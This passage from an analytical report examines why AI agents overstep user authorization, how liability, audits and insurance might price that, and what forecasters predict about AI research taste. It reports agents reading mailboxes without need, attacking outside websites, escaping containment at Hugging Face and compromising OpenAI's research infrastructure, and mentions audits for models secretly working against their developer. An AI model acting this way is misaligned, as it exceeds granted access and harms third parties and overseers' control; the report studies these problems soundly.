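Answering a question still takes someone's time. If it takes two minutes, an agent that asks one question in every run costs the imaginary company $2 a run. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped about a quarter to a third less often. Even if asking caused the whole difference, it would save the company only about $1 of its $3 in losses. An agent that asked in only one run in five, and picked the right runs, would cost 40 cents a run and might still save about $1. The company would pay for that, but training an agent to pick the right runs is harder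 than training it to ask every time.

Developers also compete on finished work, which customers can judge in the first week. The buyer in the earlier example, who notices only a quarter of her losses, values better judgment at 60 cents a run. If the model with better judgment also completed three fewer tasks in every 100, she would lose 60 cents a run in finished work, which would cancel the advantage. A developer that trains hard for restraint has to preserve almost all of its model's execution, or its customers will prefer a rival.

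The same problem affects decisions to slow down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post from around the start of December, reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants common rules partly for this reason, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company expects international standards to help with collective action problems. OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that bind its rivals, but its reasoning is sound. If customers reliably punished developers for poor judgment, holding back a bad model would win business, and developers would not need rules to keep them from losing ground.

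Buyers don't count harm to third parties. The $30 average loss includes the company's own staff time but not the harm to the colleague whose mailbox the agent read or to a stranger whose website it attacked. Customer demand is no better than user feedback at correcting this kind of overstep.

### Liability, audits and insurance

Liability could add these missing costs, and some already exists in the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking basic rules such as the duty to use only the personal data it needs. The fine usually falls on the agent's customer, because the customer decides what the data is for. If someone finds out that an agent read private records without need, it can therefore cost the customer money even if the customer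 is pleased with the email the agent wrote.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes developers pay for damage caused by defective software, including AI systems, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer damage don't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive covers damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not invasion of privacy alone or the loss of data used only for work, so most of the oversteps in the authorization benchmarks would fall outside it.

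Laws for the most advanced models target larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks including cyberattacks, weapons that could cause mass casualties, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An agent that searches a manager's mailbox falls well outside these categories. The laws therefore give developers more reason to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face than to worry about ordinary office work.

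Lawsuits may matter more than customers' demand. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the state wins, OpenAI will pay for harm its customers never saw. But a company that loses a case about agents escaping from its own systems might improve containment and leave the models' judgment unchanged.

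More liability can reduce the demand for judgment. Suppose a new law makes the company liable for $20 of harm to third parties, raising its average loss from $30 to $50. If permissions prevent 90% of oversteps and better judgment prevents 80%, the most the company would pay for judgment in place of permissions falls from $1.00 to 80 cents a run, because the additional oversteps that permissions prevent would now cost it more. If permissions prevent only 40%, the most it would pay rises from $2.40 to $3.30. So liability should encourage judgment training where permissions work badly and restrictions where they work well.

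Audits could let buyers tell models apart. An independent tester could run every leading model through the same authorization tests and publish the overstep rates, so no customer would have to spend 228 hours reviewing runs. In November, OpenAI agreed to audits of a different kind, citing its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four assessors. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

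Thezvi welcomes this but points out that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. A buyer also won't learn much from it about whether the agent she is considering will read the wrong mailbox. The assessments by METR and Transluce may lead to better tests, but that would help customers only indirectly.

Insurance would put a price on the difference between models. If an insurer charged $3.00 a run to cover the company's losses, but 60 cents for a model that oversteps 80% less often, the buyer would see a $2.40 saving on her bill without reading any logs. The insurer would need reliable overstep rates and a claims history, and it would have to update both whenever the developer replaced the model. It would also have no reason to prefer good judgment to restricted permissions, so a customer who restricted her agent would deserve an even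 larger discount, because her losses in this example would be only 30 cents a run.

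## What forecasters predict, and on what assumptions

Most published forecasts about AI judgment concern research taste rather than how often models will overstep their authority. Research taste is the ability to choose research problems and experiments as well as good researchers do. It is part of judgment about the work, and forecasters care about it because an AI with good taste could run the research that produces its successors.

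### Whether research taste is like other skills

In its June 2026 essay on AI building itself, Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. It compares taste with explaining why a joke is funny, solving linguistic riddles, and working out what another person believes, which all used to be hard for AI. But it says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and network designs can produce good taste.

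The comparison with jokes is only mildly encouraging. Pretraining data includes many jokes and explanations of them, and a reader can tell in seconds whether an explanation works. But researchers seldom write down why they chose one project over another, and the results may take years to appear. A model could learn to explain jokes from ordinary training without learning to choose projects.

In one of three possible futures that Anthropic describes, progress stalls. More compute and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and developers might need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all the leading models. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same kind of curve. That argument is reasonable for the abilities it can measure, but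 Anthropic measures the ability to choose goals least well.

In the scenario Anthropic thinks most likely, AI does most of the work of AI development while people keep choosing directions and judging results. In the remaining scenario, models also take over those decisions and design their own successors.

Anthropic argues that research could speed up a great deal even if Claude never acquires good taste. Most progress in AI comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude already does that kind of work well. But Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which holds that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people do a share $s$ of the work at their usual speed and models do the rest $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

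$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

If setting direction takes 5% of the work and models do the other 95% a hundred times faster, the whole process goes about 17 times faster, and no improvement in execution can take it past 20. Yet Anthropic says that in its most likely future 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which is at least 100 times as much per person. The human share would then have to fall to 1% of the work or less, so each human decision would have to cover far more of the work than it does now, and models would make many of the decisions that people make today. Even a future in which people only set direction therefore requires a large improvement in AI judgment, at least within projects.

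Events since June fit the scenario in which people stay in charge. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. In August, Claude models led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. A few months is too short to tell whether taste is catching up with execution, and the essay gives no date for when it might.

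### OpenAI's target for March 2028

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in the autumn of 2025 that the company would have an AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one capable of more advanced research by March 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the later goal as an AI that can handle entire research projects by itself.

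In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards the other goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

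OpenAI's automated researcher will work under human supervision, so the company could meet its target with a system that runs whole projects but leaves people to choose them. Such a system would need much better judgment than today's agents about which experiment to run next, but no particular skill at deciding which problems matter.

OpenAI's researchers don't seem to delegate much high-level planning to agents yet. The company sorted its agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. This doesn't prove that agents plan badly, because a plan takes far fewer words than a codebase and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves. The researchers weren't short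 of agents, which by mid-August worked 3.1 days for every day a person worked.

A company's target also differs from a forecast, because the company defines the goal, funds the work and announces the result. OpenAI met its intern goal on time, which is good evidence that it can improve AI execution on schedule. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will meet its March 2028 target if the remaining difficulty is judgment.

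### Taste as a separate quantity

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The model treats coding and research taste separately. It predicts when an AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, and then how long AI would take to match the company's best researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them.

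The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment she chooses. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, at first estimated that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median one, and has since raised his estimate to 4. Taste matters more as coding gets faster, because a company that can write any experiment in minutes still has a limited number of chips to run it on.

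The project therefore tested whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate. In its median case, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take about seven and a half years. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter instead. If each doubling were about 30% shorter than the last, as *AI 2027* had assumed, the five would take less than three years.

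These results depend on how quickly AI taste improves, and nobody has a long record of that. The project estimated that rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures, which assumes, as Anthropic does, that taste will behave like other skills. The forecasters say that only some of the model's numbers rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, AI would match the taste of the median researcher at an AI company around May 2030, about when it would be speeding up coding tenfold. He thought this sounded about right.

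The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's coders from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that METR's task horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also now thought that an AI would need an 80% horizon of one year, instead of three, to qualify. Both are reasons to expect faster execution, but neither is evidence about taste. A few months earlier, the project had pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years, mostly because it had changed its model, so the dates are highly uncertain.

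By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Lifland had also slightly raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves.

### Opposite results for one model

Lifland raised his estimate because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the project, the evaluation's preliminary results showed Claude Opus 5 matching "expert humans" in research taste on tasks whose answers P-Zero could verify.

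In the same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' taste on questions without verifiable answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and whose raters were strongly confident. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing.

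Opus 5 may therefore have good taste where someone can check the answer and poor taste elsewhere. Wei's verifier's rule would predict this pattern. If so, P-Zero's result is weak evidence about the kind of taste that developers find hardest to train. METR's November finding also supports this, since its staff found none of the newest models' designs for AI evaluations useful.

But *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better taste than the researchers would also lose marks. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A developer who wanted to train taste on human preferences would have to start from labels about that noisy, or hold discussions and discard the doubtful cases, as Baig and colleagues did.

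Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing and suggests a consistent bias. They found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each answers it. Training can probably correct such a bias more easily than it can supply a missing skill. With so few pairs, though, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way.

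### Why abilities might stay uneven

Some people expect the gap to last even as models improve. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI may keep improving but remain bad at important things. "Jagged" describes models that do some tasks easily but fail at others that look equally hard to people.

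One of Toner's reasons is that RL works best where developers have a good reward signal, which business strategy and event planning lack. Others are that physical work will lag behind computer work, and that in some settings people are trying to make the AI fail.

Her remaining reason, missing context, bears directly on judgment about limits. She describes a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown and has to know which guidance is out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and who can approve it. Very little of this exists in a form that anyone could paste into a model's instructions. An agent without that knowledge can't tell what it may do, however well its developer has trained it. It could still learn to ask, but it would need to know whom to ask.

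Toner says her view is consistent with AI surpassing people at most or all tasks in the long run, and that forecasters should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. A year later, the contrast between P-Zero's results and *TASTE* fits her argument about verification. Her examples of particular weaknesses are becoming outdated faster than that argument. One was a 2025 experiment in which Claude ran a small shop, sold metal objects at a loss, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. Claude has since become much better at open-ended programming tasks.

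*The Shape of AI*, from the business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, argues that small weaknesses become bottlenecks because a system works only as well as its worst component. Its example is memory, which had improved very little even though GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-5 overall.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) writes in *Jagged Intelligence* that people who are skilled at one thing are often skilled at similar things, but that this is not true of AI. An employer relies on that link when promoting a good engineer to a job choosing projects. The link may not hold for an AI agent, so a rising task horizon is weak evidence that its judgment will improve.

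### What reinforcement learning fails to teach

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). Sutskever finds it strange that models do so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first. He suggests that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, and that developers, often unintentionally, design training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

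Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and has the better career, because what she learned carries over to other work. Sutskever says that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

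He expects one improvement to RL that bears closely on judgment. A value function estimates, partway through a run, how much reward the agent will end up with. Write $V(s_t)$ for the estimate at step $t$. Ordinary RL waits until the end and scores the whole run, but with a value function the algorithm can score each step by how much it changed the agent's prospects:

$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

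Suppose an agent pursues an idea for a thousand steps and its value estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as the idea turns out to be a dead end. If we ignore the discount and any reward along the way, those steps share a total penalty of 0.5, so the model can learn to avoid or abandon such ideas without finishing the run. Sutskever adds that developers could get the same results without a value function, only more slowly.

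A value function predicts only what the reward measures, so better value functions would improve an AI's judgment about the work itself, but its judgment about limits would still depend on the penalties the developer adds.

Patel raised the alternative of adding practice tasks that reward taste directly. Kokotajlo thinks something like this could work. He finds it plausible that much larger versions of current systems, trained on a far wider range of tasks, could automate almost all AI research, and that learning from a company's whole fleet of deployed agents might make up for how slowly each one learns. Sutskever also expects models to learn on the job, like an eager 15-year-old who knows little, but he thinks this requires a better way of learning. He takes people as proof that one exists and says he can't discuss his ideas about it publicly.

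The evidence so far doesn't settle which forecast is right. Anthropic's gains on open-ended programming suggest that more practice helps a lot in a field with many checkable tasks, but the near-chance results on *TASTE* suggest that the gains don't carry over to judging research proposals.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave Patel a similar assessment in October 2025, in an interview with a section titled "RL is terrible". He expected useful agents to take a decade. Willison (2025), in *AGI is still a decade away*, highlights Karpathy's definition of an agent as almost like an employee or intern whom you would hire. OpenAI now says that it has a research intern, but its definition requires only that the intern do well-defined tasks under direction. An employee must also know what she is allowed to do and when to ask, so Karpathy's standard implicitly includes judgment about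 limits. Only one year of the ten has passed, so his forecast is hard to score.

Two other arguments suggest that the gap between AI judgment and execution will last. Ord estimates that RL will soon become too expensive to scale, which implies that developers can't rely on it to produce judgment as a by-product. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that reliability improves where developers work on it, so the size of the gap depends partly on developers' priorities.

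### No dates for staying within limits

None of these forecasters gives a date or probability for agents that reliably stay within what users authorised, and forecasting platforms don't appear to have a question about it either. The platforms focus on when general AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 post cites a combined estimate from two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, that gives even odds of general AI by 2030.

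Halstead comes closest to addressing this question in the August update. He thinks "epistemics and alignment", roughly how well models reason about what is true and whether they behave as people intend, might delay the replacement of human coders. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent is only as useful as the weaker of its technical skill and its alignment. If skill doubles every year and alignment improves by 30% a year, the agent's usefulness will eventually grow by only 30% a year, however high its benchmark scores are.

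OpenAI warns, more vaguely, that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Anthropic describes a future in which models improve themselves by building their successors. The rare misbehaviour of today's models could then become more frequent and less understood, or the models could be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't solve the problem. These warnings are all conditional, and none can be checked on a set date.

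The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdowns caused by oversteps. One such slowdown began in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. RL computing power fell sharply while teams adapted to the restrictions that followed. In August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for a different reason, early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for RL on that class of model fell by a further 59% in a week, but growth in RL on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Restrictions on a single model may therefore delay that model more than they delay AI research as a whole.

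Forecasters probably avoid the subject because authorization tests, unlike METR's task horizons, have no long series of past results to extend. Someone could still pose a usable question, such as whether, by the end of 2027, any model will cleanly complete 95% of a new set of tasks like those in AuthorizationBench. The tasks would have to be new because developers could train on the published ones.

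### Which forecasts can all be true

| Forecast | Made | Kind of judgment | Main assumption | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: taste may improve as other skills did | June 2026 | The work | Trends in measured abilities extend to taste | Opus 5 not close to replacing researchers |
| OpenAI: automated researcher by March 2028 | Autumn 2025 | The work | Agents progress from set tasks to whole projects | Intern goal met on time, by its own measure |
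| AI Futures Project: median researcher's taste around May 2030 | December 2025 | The work | Taste improves about as fast as other skills did | Coding dates now earlier; mixed results on taste |
| Toner: uneven abilities may persist | October 2025 | The work, partly limits | Uncheckable tasks and missing context hold AI back | Fits the *TASTE* results |
| Sutskever: more scale won't be enough | November 2025 | The work | Current methods generalise poorly | Fits *TASTE*, less so open-ended programming |
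| Karpathy: agents will take a decade | October 2025 | Both, by implication | An agent must be worth hiring | Too early to score |
| Ord: returns to RL will slow | October 2025 | Neither directly | Slopes from OpenAI's charts still hold | Task horizons kept growing quickly |
| Rabanser and colleagues: reliability needs its own effort | 2026 | Both, in part | Past gains came from targeted work | Fits GPT-6 Cyber's gains on scope |

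No forecast in the table is mainly about limits, and several are compatible with each other. OpenAI could have a supervised AI researcher in 2028 that runs projects well while people still choose the projects, as in the future Anthropic thinks most likely, and AI abilities could remain as uneven as Toner expects. Ord's slowdown fits the AI Futures Project's view better than it might seem, because in December 2025 Kokotajlo attributed the recent speed-up in AI progress mainly to the rapid scaling of RL and expected growth to fall back as RL came to dominate training compute. The conclusion about targeted effort is consistent with every other forecast, because it includes no estimate of how much effort developers will make.

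Sutskever disagrees with the optimistic forecasters about whether current methods can produce taste at all, but his forecast is consistent with Anthropic's scenario in which progress stalls. Karpathy's ten-year timeline is also hard to reconcile with forecasts that AI will replace a company's coders in 2028 or 2030, unless coding turns out to need much less judgment than an ordinary job.

Repeatedly testing models' taste on uncheckable questions could help decide between Sutskever's view and Anthropic's. Scores that climbed over several generations of models without a new training method would favor Anthropic's view, while scores that stayed near chance as task horizons kept doubling would favor Sutskever's. *TASTE* is too small for this, since detecting a rise from 60% to 70% between two models could take about 350 pairs of proposals, almost four times as many as it has.
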